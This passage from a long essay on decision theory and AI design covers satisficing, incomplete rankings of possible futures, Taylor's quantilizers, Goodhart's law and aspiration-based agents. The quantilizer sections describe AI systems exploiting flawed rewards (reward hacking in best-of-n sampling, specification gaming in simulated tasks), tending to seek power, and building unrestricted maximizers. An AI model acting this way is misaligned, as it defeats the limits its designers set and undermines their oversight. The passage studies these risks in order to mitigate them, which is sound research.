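| All reachable stars, one of them bad | 10²² | 1 | 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| Vast goods and bads, nearly balanced | 10¹⁷ + 1 | 10¹⁷ | Almost 0 | 0.5 |

With separate aggregation, a civilization that fills 10²² stars and makes only one of them bad loses half of the achievable value. If bads count for more than goods, or have no limit, an even smaller amount of bad is enough to lose that much. The view is fussy because it requires a mostly-great future to contain almost nothing bad.

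Joint aggregation makes the view easygoing but has a strange consequence, shown in the last row of the table. A future with an enormous amount of suffering and an equal amount of good is worth no more than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia makes it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if there is no lower limit, or a very low one, human extinction may be preferable on this view, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one. They conclude that only a narrow group of views is easygoing and that these aren't very plausible.

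MacAskill later developed another bounded view with Christian Tarsney, one of the people who proved the result about Patricia and Quentin. In this view, set out in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), each additional copy of a similar experience adds less value than the one before. In a toy version with nine types of experience, endless copies of one type can reach a value of at most 6 out of a possible 9, so a world needs variety to approach the limit. The view doesn't make eutopia easy, because common-sense utopia might still score very low on the bounded scale. MacAskill explains in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that a future full of joyful and diverse humanlike lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it contained no alien or AI-like kinds of experience.

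### From a narrow target to a probability

Even if only a narrow range of possible futures is near-best, people might still reach one by aiming for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers design them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people will come to agree on what is best, or whether those who know what is best can achieve most of it by trading with everyone else. They think trade is the more likely route. MacAskill previously estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. These considerations raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

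Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that today's moral agreement is good evidence of agreement later, partly because much of it is about things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. Two moral views might agree on many early improvements, such as curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, and then conflict because a near-best future on one view rules out a near-best future on the other. If both views supply admissible scales, the shared improvements are better on every scale, but the two near-best futures are unranked. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the conflict as a disagreement in which one side may be right. With a partial ordering, the conflict could remain even after everyone has finished reflecting.

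### Without completeness

The technical part of Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument covers only views that rank every pair of prospects. In a footnote, they call completeness a "very substantive assumption" and leave for further work the question of how a highly incomplete ordering would affect their conclusions.

These definitions assume that all futures can be ranked. The best feasible future is the one at a given percentile when all futures are ordered by how good they are, so if there is more than one scale of goodness, it may be a different future on each. The value of a future is the one probability *p* at which the future and the gamble are equally good. If the future can't be ranked against the gamble for a range of probabilities, there is no such *p*.

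In discussing moral uncertainty, for example, they compare three views that disagree about limits on value, and use the figures to illustrate what someone unsure which view is correct should do. The same figures can serve as three admissible scales if we assume that the same future is best on all of them.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
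| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia is mostly great on two of the scales and almost worthless on the third. It is better than any gamble with less than a 0.01% chance of the best feasible future, and worse than any with more than an 80% chance. It cannot be ranked against any gamble in between, including the coin toss that defines "mostly great", so there is no settled answer to whether it is mostly great.

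Common-sense utopia is still better than extinction and short of near-best on every scale. The best feasible future is better than common-sense utopia on every scale, so someone who could have either for certain couldn't justify choosing common-sense utopia by saying that the two are unranked. They would need something like Slote's claim. The gap matters only because no one can have the best feasible future for certain.

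Improving the future can also matter more than ensuring survival when some futures cannot be ranked. Let *S* be the probability of survival and *F* the value of the future if we survive. Raising *F* to 1 adds *S*(1 − *F*), while guaranteeing survival adds (1 − *S*)*F*, so improving the future adds more whenever *S* is greater than *F*. Suppose that survival reliably leads to common-sense utopia and that *S* is 0.9. Improving the future then adds 2.25 times as much as guaranteeing survival on the two bounded scales, and about 90,000 times as much on the unbounded one. If *S* were 0.7, guaranteeing survival would add more on the bounded scales but not on the unbounded one, so the comparison would be unsettled.

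Moorhouse and MacAskill could reply that the two scales on which common-sense utopia scores 0.8 don't belong in the set, since easygoing views have such strange consequences. Without those scales, common-sense utopia would clearly not be mostly great. This is probably their best response, but the unbounded scale ranks a tiny chance of eutopia above a guaranteed wonderful world, which many people find unacceptable. If that isn't enough to exclude the unbounded scale, it is hard to be confident that the other two should be excluded.

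### A safe option and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare two policies with the following probabilities:

| Policy | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If we treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, we can calculate an expected score for each policy on each scale. For example, the safety-focused policy scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 on the scale bounded above and below.

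| Policy | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 |

The upside-focused policy is better on the first scale and worse on the other two, so the policies are unranked. If these are the only options, Sen's rule permits either. Maxipok would favour the safety-focused policy, because its risk of catastrophe is 5% rather than 30%.

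The risk of dystopia explains the huge negative score, but the two policies would be unranked even without that risk. If the upside-focused policy led to extinction instead of dystopia, it would score 0.7 on every scale. Its chance of eutopia would have to rise above 77% before it was better than the other policy on all three scales.

A careless version of the safety-focused policy might have a 10% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of common-sense utopia. It would score slightly less than the original on the unbounded scale and 0.73 on the other two. Like A-minus, it is unranked against one alternative and worse than another. Someone who considers common-sense utopia good enough might accept the careless policy, since it will probably lead there, but Sen's rule forbids choosing it when the careful version is available. The gap therefore permits choosing a safe route to common-sense utopia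 over a gamble on eutopia, but not taking unnecessary risks along the way.

### Averaging the scales

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't treat the two policies as unranked. Someone who is unsure which moral view is correct might average the scores from each view, weighting them by how likely each view is to be true. With a third of the weight on each view, common-sense utopia scores about 0.533, so it barely counts as mostly great. With more than 37.5% of the weight on the unbounded view, it falls short of mostly great.

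An average also depends on how we match the units of the different scales. The table assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, this choice is arbitrary, and there are other ways to compare value across moral theories:

- **Range normalization** makes the difference between the worst and the best feasible futures the same on every scale.
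- **Variance normalization** gives every scale the same spread over some fixed distribution of outcomes.
- **Pairwise comparison** looks for something that two views agree about. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above both count bads linearly, so we can assume that they agree on how bad the worst feasible future is. The two bounded views agree on how far the ceiling is above extinction.

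Applying three of these methods to the scores in the tables gives different winners.

| What the scales are assumed to share | Average for safety-focused | Average for upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Distance from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise agreement | 167 | 1,667 |

For the last row, we multiply the unbounded scale by 10,000 so that its worst future equals the worst future on the scale that is bounded only above. Moorhouse and MacAskill also tried variance normalization, with further assumptions about the distribution, and found the safety-focused policy slightly better than the other.

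Moorhouse and MacAskill reject methods that fix the distance between two extreme outcomes, because these depend on how large the reachable universe is. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that it is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using such a method would have had to respond by cutting the influence of the unbounded view by a factor of a billion, which seems absurd. On the methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible, the unbounded view has more influence over choices between good futures, so the combined ranking tends to be fussy too. But they draw only tentative conclusions, since plausible methods give different answers about which policy is better.

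A partial ordering avoids the problem because it doesn't require comparing units between columns, but it gives no basis for choosing between the two policies. The policies can still be ranked under moral uncertainty, since the correct view may rank them even if we don't know which view that is. But someone who is uncertain and also thinks there is no fact about how to match the scales can't calculate an average either, so they have much the same reasons for leaving the two policies unranked.

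### Improving the ship or steering for the island

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching eutopia to sailing to a small, distant island. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* agreed that the island is small but preferred to picture society as a ship already moving through better and worse regions of the sea. The reader argued for improving the ship so that it reliably moves towards better regions. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's own analysis, a society that aims for the island will probably miss it, whereas improving the ship does some good along the way.

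Moorhouse agreed with much of this. A strategy that maximizes the chance of a great future could be bad, for instance if it involved giving one group all the power and hoping the group used it well. Moorhouse described aiming for great futures as a heuristic for finding actions with high expected value, and added that the action with the highest expected value isn't always the right one. Moorhouse hoped that, in practice, aiming for great futures and improving ordinary ones would mostly involve the same actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

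A partial ordering makes it harder to use the heuristic of making a mostly-great future more likely. On the unbounded scale, the upside-focused policy has a 70% chance of a mostly-great future and the safety-focused policy has a 5% chance. On the two bounded scales, common-sense utopia counts as mostly great, so the safety-focused policy's chance rises to 95% while the upside-focused policy's stays at 70%. The heuristic therefore doesn't help people choose between the policies unless they have already chosen a scale.

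By contrast, people can often agree that a reform is better on every scale without knowing what the best future looks like. Because "better than" is transitive, a series of such reforms can't take them from A to a worse version of A, as swaps between unranked futures can. But the series might end at common-sense utopia when a path with a worse start would have led to the best feasible future. The reader cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, whose book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* discusses cases where the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. People then have to choose between a reliable improvement and a gamble on something better, and these options may be unranked in the same way as the two policies.

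Moorhouse also warned against treating a future that achieves a tiny fraction of the best feasible value as hollow or neutral. Common-sense utopia might achieve only 0.00001 of that value and still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than humanity has ever known. "Mostly great" is a relative threshold, so a future can fall far short of it and still pass any absolute threshold a satisficer would be likely to set. This counters the suggestion that common-sense utopia would be a bad outcome, but it gives no reason to turn down a better one.

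### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes aiming first for an intermediate state. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines *viatopia* as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will keep options open. Similarly, people might be able to recognize a society well placed to find a near-best future before they know what that future looks like.

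MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopianism means choosing an ideal society and aiming for it, but past utopias often look terrible to later generations, and ours might too. Protopianism, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees much to like in it but thinks it won't be enough during the transition to AI that far exceeds human abilities. People will then face many huge problems at once, such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and will need a way to decide which matter most.

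He provisionally lists some goods that would help a society whatever future it was aiming for, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. Viatopia would also keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win over time. It would need to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. This stability is in some tension with keeping options open, because a society that protects its way of making decisions also makes it harder to adopt a better one.

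Viatopia is attractive if some futures are unranked, since people can work towards it without first ranking all the futures it might lead to. Reflection might close the gaps in the ordering if they are what Sen calls tentative, but not if they are assertive. In that case, there may be no single near-best future to be on track for. The definition of viatopia could instead require that society be able to avoid any future that is worse on every admissible scale than another it could still reach. Small-plus and Large could then both be acceptable, but Small could not be while Small-plus was still reachable.

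Some of the same figures can show what viatopia would have to achieve. Suppose that aiming for viatopia carries a 5% risk of extinction. If humanity survives, it has a probability *q* of reaching the best feasible future and otherwise ends up in common-sense utopia. Aiming for viatopia then scores about 0.95*q* on the unbounded scale and 0.76 + 0.19*q* on the other two. It is better than the safety-focused policy on every scale when *q* is above about 5%, but better than the upside-focused policy on every scale only when *q* is above about 63%. Below 63%, viatopia and the upside-focused policy are unranked.

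Taking time to reflect, like pausing before launching an AI that could cure ageing, may be better on a scale that counts all future people but worse on one that counts only people alive today. If so, even the choice between acting now and waiting until we understand value better may be between options that cannot be ranked.

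## Quantilizers: limiting optimization because the measure of value may be wrong

So far we have assumed that each scale scores every future correctly by its own standard. An AI system would have to use a score that engineers wrote down or trained, and that score could be wrong. Engineers therefore have a reason not to have the system choose the highest-scoring action, even if they want the best possible outcome.

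### An agent with a threshold

The simplest way to build an AI system that satisfices is to score its possible actions and let it take any that meets a threshold. Suppose the system trades on the stock market and accepts any plan with an expected profit of at least $1 million. A cautious portfolio could pass, but so would a scheme that makes $1 billion by crashing the market, because the threshold excludes only plans that score too low. The system's choice between them depends on how it searches for plans, and its goal does not favour the portfolio.

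A satisficing system could also meet its target by building a second system that maximizes profit. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this an obvious objection to satisficing agents, since maximizing can be an extremely effective way to satisfice. Having the system maximize its probability of making $1 million doesn't help. Like maxipok, that rule has only two grades of outcome but still maximizes, so the system could always try to raise the probability from 99.9% to 99.99% by gaining more control over the market.

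A system could instead choose at random among the plans that meet its threshold. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses Pac-Man to show that this can still favour survival. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks at random among those worth at least 3. In two of the six possible orders it is certain to survive, and in the other four it is equally likely to survive or die. More generally, if one set of outcomes contains two copies of another, at least twice as many assignments of utility make a satisficer favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Staying alive and keeping options open usually gives access to a larger set of outcomes, so a threshold doesn't remove the tendency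 to seek power.

### Goodhart's law

Extreme actions are dangerous because the score is only a stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen. The measure may predict the goal imperfectly, so a coach who picks players by height alone will be disappointed by their ability. It may be correlated with the goal without causing it, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. Other agents may manipulate it. In the fourth, *extremal Goodhart*, strong optimization leads to unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds. This is hard to anticipate because the measure may work well until the optimization becomes strong enough.

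How much harm this does depends on how often the measure is very wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If they follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines how the average goal value among the top-scoring fraction of options changes as that fraction shrinks. Stricter selection stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

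### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design for this problem in a 2016 workshop paper. A *quantilizer* chooses an action as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution *D* that people trust, such as the probability that a human would take each action.
2. Rank the actions by their score.
3. Starting from the top, keep actions until they account for a fraction *q* of the base probability.
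4. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With *q* = 0.1, the system samples from the top-scoring tenth of the base distribution. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution includes.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the resulting probabilities. An action ranked above the cut-off has probability *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q*, and one below it has probability 0. If the cut-off falls partway through an action's base probability, that action gets the remaining probability.

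Taylor's guarantee concerns costs that the score leaves out. Let *C*(*a*) be the hidden cost of action *a*, and suppose it is never negative. Then

expected cost under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under *D*.

The proof takes three steps:

1. No action is more than 1/*q* times as likely under *Q* as under *D*. This is immediate for actions above or below the cut-off. It also holds for the action at the cut-off, because that action and those above it have a total base probability of at least *q*. The probability left for it is therefore at most *D*(*a*)/*q*.
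2. Multiply both sides of *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* by *C*(*a*). The inequality still holds because *C*(*a*) isn't negative.
3. Add up the results over all actions.

The proof makes no assumptions about the score, so the guarantee holds however bad the score is. A designer can also use the guarantee to choose *q*. If the average hidden cost under *D* is 0.1 and an expected cost of 2 is acceptable, *q* can be as low as 0.1/2 = 0.05.

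Taylor proved that no other strategy does better by this standard. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under *D*, its expected cost could exceed the bound, because all the hidden cost might fall on that action. Among the strategies that respect the limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected score because it puts as much probability on the top-scoring actions as the limit allows.

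### One disaster among a thousand actions

Suppose there are 1,000 actions, all equally likely under the base distribution. One is a disaster that does 1,000 units of hidden harm, and the flawed score ranks it first. The other 999 do no hidden harm.

| Agent | Actions it chooses from | Chance of disaster | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (*q* = 1) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.05 | 50 | 2% | 20 |
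| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

The maximizer always takes the disastrous action, while the quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 takes it one time in 50. Its expected hidden cost is 20 times the imitator's, the most the bound allows. A threshold agent that accepts the same 50 actions has no such limit, because it could choose the disastrous action every time.

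The bound protects only against disasters that are rare in the base distribution. If the top 50 actions were all disastrous and the rest were safe, a random action would cause a disaster only 5% of the time, but the quantilizer would always cause one. This is still within the bound, since 20 times 5% is 100%.

Lowering *q* can improve the result up to a point and then make it worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a base probability of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a "hack" with a base probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4. The reward gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to a spurious feature that is strong in the hack. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so a maximizer picks the hack. The example doesn't include a quantilizer, but we can calculate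 how one would do.

| *q* | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The reward in the table rises as *q* falls, so someone who watched only the reward would keep lowering *q*. But true quality peaks when *q* is 0.51, and by 0.05 it is lower than if the system had imitated the base distribution.

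### A different reason for settling for less

MIRI presents quantilization as a way of making satisficing precise, but the reason for quantilizing differs from Slote's reason for satisficing. Slote held that a person may knowingly choose the worse of two options because it is good enough. Someone who builds a quantilizer can accept a strict duty to do the best and still doubt that the top-scoring action is the best one. Quantilizers are a response to the second of two main technical obstacles that *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists: specifying the right objective, and avoiding unintended consequences when the objective is not quite right.

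If the score were known to be correct, quantilizing would only lose value. With actions worth 1 to 1,000 units and *q* = 0.05, a quantilizer would average 975.5 units, while the best action would yield 1,000. Pettit's objection to picking an option after identifying a better one would then apply, but it doesn't when the score is unreliable, because a higher score doesn't establish that an action is better.

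Unlike Chappell's limit on willpower, this reason for limiting optimization also applies to machines that find nothing difficult. But it doesn't justify every suboptimal choice. A-minus is future A with an avoidable disease added. We can see that A is better without a reliable measure of the value of whole civilizations, so doubt about the measure is no reason to choose A-minus.

### When the score is partial

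An AI system could have several admissible scales instead of one score. This may seem to make the system milder, since a partial ordering leaves more options open. The results below follow from the definitions already given and are not findings from the literature on quantilizers.

Sen's rule, which permits any undominated option, isn't a form of mild optimization and doesn't protect against errors in the scales. Suppose the 1,000 actions are scored on two scales, each with its own flaw, so that one disastrous action ranks first on the first scale and a different one ranks first on the second. Nothing else scores as high as either action on the scale where it ranks first, so both are undominated and Sen's rule permits them. If the same disastrous action ranks first on both scales, it outscores every other action on both, and Sen's rule requires it. Levi's rule offers no more protection, since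 it chooses only among actions that are best on some scale or weighted average of scales.

Quantilizing does extend to several scales. For each scale *i*, build a quantilizer *Q*ᵢ with the same *D* and *q*. Then choose a scale at random, with probability *w*ᵢ, and use its quantilizer. The overall probability of action *a* is

*Q*(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ(*a*) ≤ Σ *w*ᵢ*D*(*a*)/*q* = *D*(*a*)/*q*,

because the probabilities *w*ᵢ add up to 1. The expected hidden cost is therefore still at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, however many scales there are. With two equally likely scales and *q* = 0.05, a disaster that comes first on one scale and outside the top 50 on the other has a probability of 1%. If it comes first on both, it has a probability of 2%.

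This method doesn't require an exchange rate between the scales, because multiplying every score on one scale by ten doesn't change its top 50 actions. Somebody still has to choose the probabilities *w*ᵢ, which determine how often each scale is used, but the safety bound doesn't depend on them.

The mixture can still choose an action that another available action beats on every scale. If A and A-minus are both among the top 50 on both scales, each has a 2% chance of being chosen. Removing all such dominated actions before sampling would prevent this, but it can break the bound. If only 10 of the 1,000 actions are undominated, sampling among them gives each a probability of 10%, which is 100 times its base rate.

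No other repair can satisfy both requirements in every case. When one flawed action comes first on every scale, Sen's rule gives it a probability of 1, while the bound limits its probability to *D*(*a*)/*q*, which is 2% in the example. So a designer who wants the guarantee has to let the system take actions that are dominated according to its scores. Sen's rule doesn't allow this, but it is about options that really are better, and the designer doubts that the scores show which those are. Where people are sure of an improvement, as with the cure for the disease, they could build it into every plan in the base distribution, so that A-minus would no longer be among the options.

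### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate the average error under it. Records of human behaviour may serve for ordinary tasks, but they contain few if any examples of decisions like settling a galaxy or choosing a civilization's future. A convenient substitute, such as a uniform distribution, has its own bias. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, under most utility functions, a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over outcomes tends towards larger sets of outcomes, as satisficers and maximizers do.

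The guarantee also assumes that the score never understates an action's value. Carey extends it to cases where actions can be somewhat better than they look. Suppose the base distribution has an average hidden cost of one unit and *q* is 0.05. If there are no hidden benefits, the quantilizer's expected result is at most 20 units below its expected score. If any action may be up to one unit better than its score, the bound rises to 39 units, because hidden benefits among the other 95% of actions can offset more harm in the top 5% without changing the average. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only imitation has a guarantee, and a quantilizer with *q* below 1 has none.

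*When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the case without limits as the right model for a fully general, autonomous AI system, because even ordinary actions can have complex effects far into the future. It describes quantilization as more promising for narrower tasks, but only if doing somewhat better than a human is enough and people have put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations. The system must also not make rare actions with enormous unseen benefits less frequent. This last condition is hard to meet when the whole future is at stake, because a quantilizer never takes an action outside its top fraction.

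Repeated choices also weaken the protection. A 2% risk per decision gives an 87% chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent decisions, compared with about 10% for the imitator. The protection is weaker still if harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each among the top 50 when its turn comes. The imitator would take this sequence once in a billion attempts. The quantilizer would take it eight times in a million, which is 8,000 times as often. Quantilizing over whole plans reduces the factor to 20, but the system needs a trusted distribution over whole plans and can do only about as well as the top 5% of them.

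A quantilizer may also turn itself into a maximizer or build one. MIRI hopes this will rarely happen if building a maximizer is very unusual under the base distribution. If people would take that step one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 takes it at most one time in 50,000. But if the demonstrations come from AI engineers, building a powerful optimizer might be ordinary. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method of choosing actions when it improves itself or builds other agents. The successor might use the same score without the limit on optimization.

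### Experiments with limited optimization

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the true aim. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line but was scored for moving to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was scored for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers earned points, which the designer didn't want. People supplied 901 demonstrations for the first task, 3,835 for the second and 380 for the third.

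Reinforcement learning agents trained to maximize the score did so on all three tasks but did badly at the true aim. The quantilizers did better than these agents, but only one, with *q* = 0.01 in the hopping task, clearly beat imitation. In the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the systems learned from samples and only approximated a true quantilizer.

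Language models allow a more practical test, using a method close to quantilizing called *best-of-n* sampling. A model writes *n* answers to a question, and a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, selects the one it scores highest. An answer can be selected only if it is among the *n* samples, and the probability of that is at most *n* times its base probability, so best-of-*n* obeys the same limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*. In the example with 1,000 actions, best-of-20 takes the disastrous one 1.98% of the time.

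As *n* grows, the true quality of the chosen answer often rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) attributes this mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stricter or reverses exactly once. They also tested a softer alternative to best-of-*n*, which samples *n* answers and takes the one with the highest score. The softer rule picks one of the *n* answers at random, favouring higher scores. In their first experiment, a small language model wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the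 score match true quality except among the top-scoring answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when this affected only the top 5%, the softer rule, tuned to the right strength, achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50.

The second experiment used reward models whose errors arose in training. The researchers trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and used a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. In cases where stricter selection raised true quality at first and then lowered it, they could tune the strictness to stop at the peak. When selecting by the score lowered true quality from the start, the best strategy was not to select at all.

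This tuning requires some access to true quality, at least once. A quantilizer's bound holds without such access, but setting *q* sensibly still requires an estimate of the average hidden cost. The softer rule is therefore most useful where people can check a sample of results, as they can with answers to prompts but not with whole futures.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, kept best-of-*n* but changed the score. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, write up to 512 answers to each question in three test sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the number of samples that worked best and at 512.

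| Test set | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On school mathematics, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two test sets, choosing the most typical answer regardless of reward worked best. The network had trained only on school mathematics, so its estimate of what is typical carried over to those sets better than the reward did. This supports the idea that imitation can beat any amount of optimization when the score is bad enough.

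Yu and colleagues criticize methods that keep the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original, because these methods treat all unusual answers alike, even the better ones. The same criticism applies to quantilizers, which limit every action to 1/*q* times its base probability. A penalty can distinguish between unusual answers, but it lacks the quantilizer's guarantee that expected hidden harm is at most 1/*q* times its level under the base distribution, whichever actions cause the harm. Best-of-512 has the same kind of guarantee, but with a factor of 512.

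### The cost in performance

Limiting optimization sacrifices performance whenever the score is accurate. In the language-model experiments, moderate selection gave better results than strong selection, but those experiments used small models with weak reward models, so they may understate this loss. A developer with a better score would lose more by limiting optimization, and would benefit only if the score failed somewhere that nobody had checked.

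One variant limits how far ahead a system optimizes instead of how hard. *MONA* (2025) describes the length of the planning horizon as a setting that can be adjusted to trade performance for safety. A system that doesn't plan many steps ahead has no incentive to carry out a long scheme to exploit its reward, though it might still find one by chance. *MONA* offers no strict guarantee against this, and a shorter horizon doesn't always mean a lower reward.

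Better training may not remove the need to limit optimization. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple test environments for language models and concluded that exploitation of a flawed reward results from optimizing it with a capable model, rather than from particular training choices. If so, the case for limiting optimization gets stronger as systems become more capable, but the commercial pressure against limiting it also grows.

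## AI designs without one complete scale: target ranges and unranked options

A quantilizer limits how hard an AI system pursues a score, but the score still ranks every action. Some researchers want to avoid using a single score, because people care about several things and often can't say how much of one is worth giving up for another. One family of designs gives the system a target range for each of several measures. Another lets the system treat two options as unranked.

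### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that keeps several measures separate and doesn't maximize any of them. People give the agent an *aspiration set*, which contains every combination of expected totals on those measures that they would accept. In one example, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

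The agent needs a model of its environment that lists the possible states, the actions available, and the probability of every result. From this it works out which expected totals it could achieve from each state. It then passes the target down from step to step:

1. It gives each candidate action a target of its own and chooses probabilities for the actions, so that these targets average out to something inside the current target.
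2. It draws an action at random with those probabilities.
3. It gives each state that might follow a target for the remaining steps, so that gains and later targets, averaged over chance, stay inside the action's target.
4. It acts, observes the new state, and starts again with that state's target.

Suppose an AI system plans a settlement over two decades. In each decade it can either improve lives, which adds 4 points for quality of life, or add people, which adds 4 points for population. Its target is an expected total of 5 to 6 points for quality of life and 2 to 3 for population.

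Adding people first would by itself miss the target, because it would leave only one decade for improving lives and quality could reach only 4. But the system can still choose this action with probability one half if it balances the shortfall with an action that overshoots on quality.

| First decade | Probability | Target for both decades | Target for the second decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add people | 1/2 | Quality 4, numbers 4 | Quality 4, numbers 0 |
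| Improve lives | 1/2 | Quality 6 to 8, numbers 0 to 2 | Quality 2 to 4, numbers 0 to 2 |

The targets for both decades average out to 5 to 6 for quality and 2 to 3 for numbers, as required. Outcomes in this example don't depend on luck, so step 3 only subtracts what the first decade has already added. If the system improves lives in the first decade, it may do so again in the second with any probability from one half to 1. It could also raise the probability of adding people first to three quarters, but then, after a first decade of improving lives, it would have no choice but to improve them again in the second.

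This plan can produce only 8 points of quality with no added people, or 4 points of each. The average is inside the target range, but neither result is. Meeting the target on average may be fine for a shopper who buys fruit every week, but a civilization has only one history. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that reduce the variation in the total. They also show that the measures can be probabilities of events. People could then ask for at least a 90% chance of a future that scores 4 or more on both scales, and at most a 1% chance of extinction, if some plan can achieve both.

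Dima and colleagues prove that if a target overlaps the set of feasible totals, the agent can follow these steps without ever entering a state from which it can no longer meet the target. With *d* measures, it can use *d* + 1 fixed plans to guide its choices. The computation for each decision grows linearly with the number of actions and polynomially with the number of measures. They only conjecture that suitable plans can be found quickly. In 1,000 simulations for each *d* from one to eight, the search took fewer than 2*d* + 1 attempts on average.

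These guarantees assume that the agent's model is accurate and that the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state. Nobody has an accurate model of a civilization's future. However, the method for passing down targets gives the same result if we change the unit of one measure, so it doesn't need an exchange rate between measures.

### What a range permits and forbids

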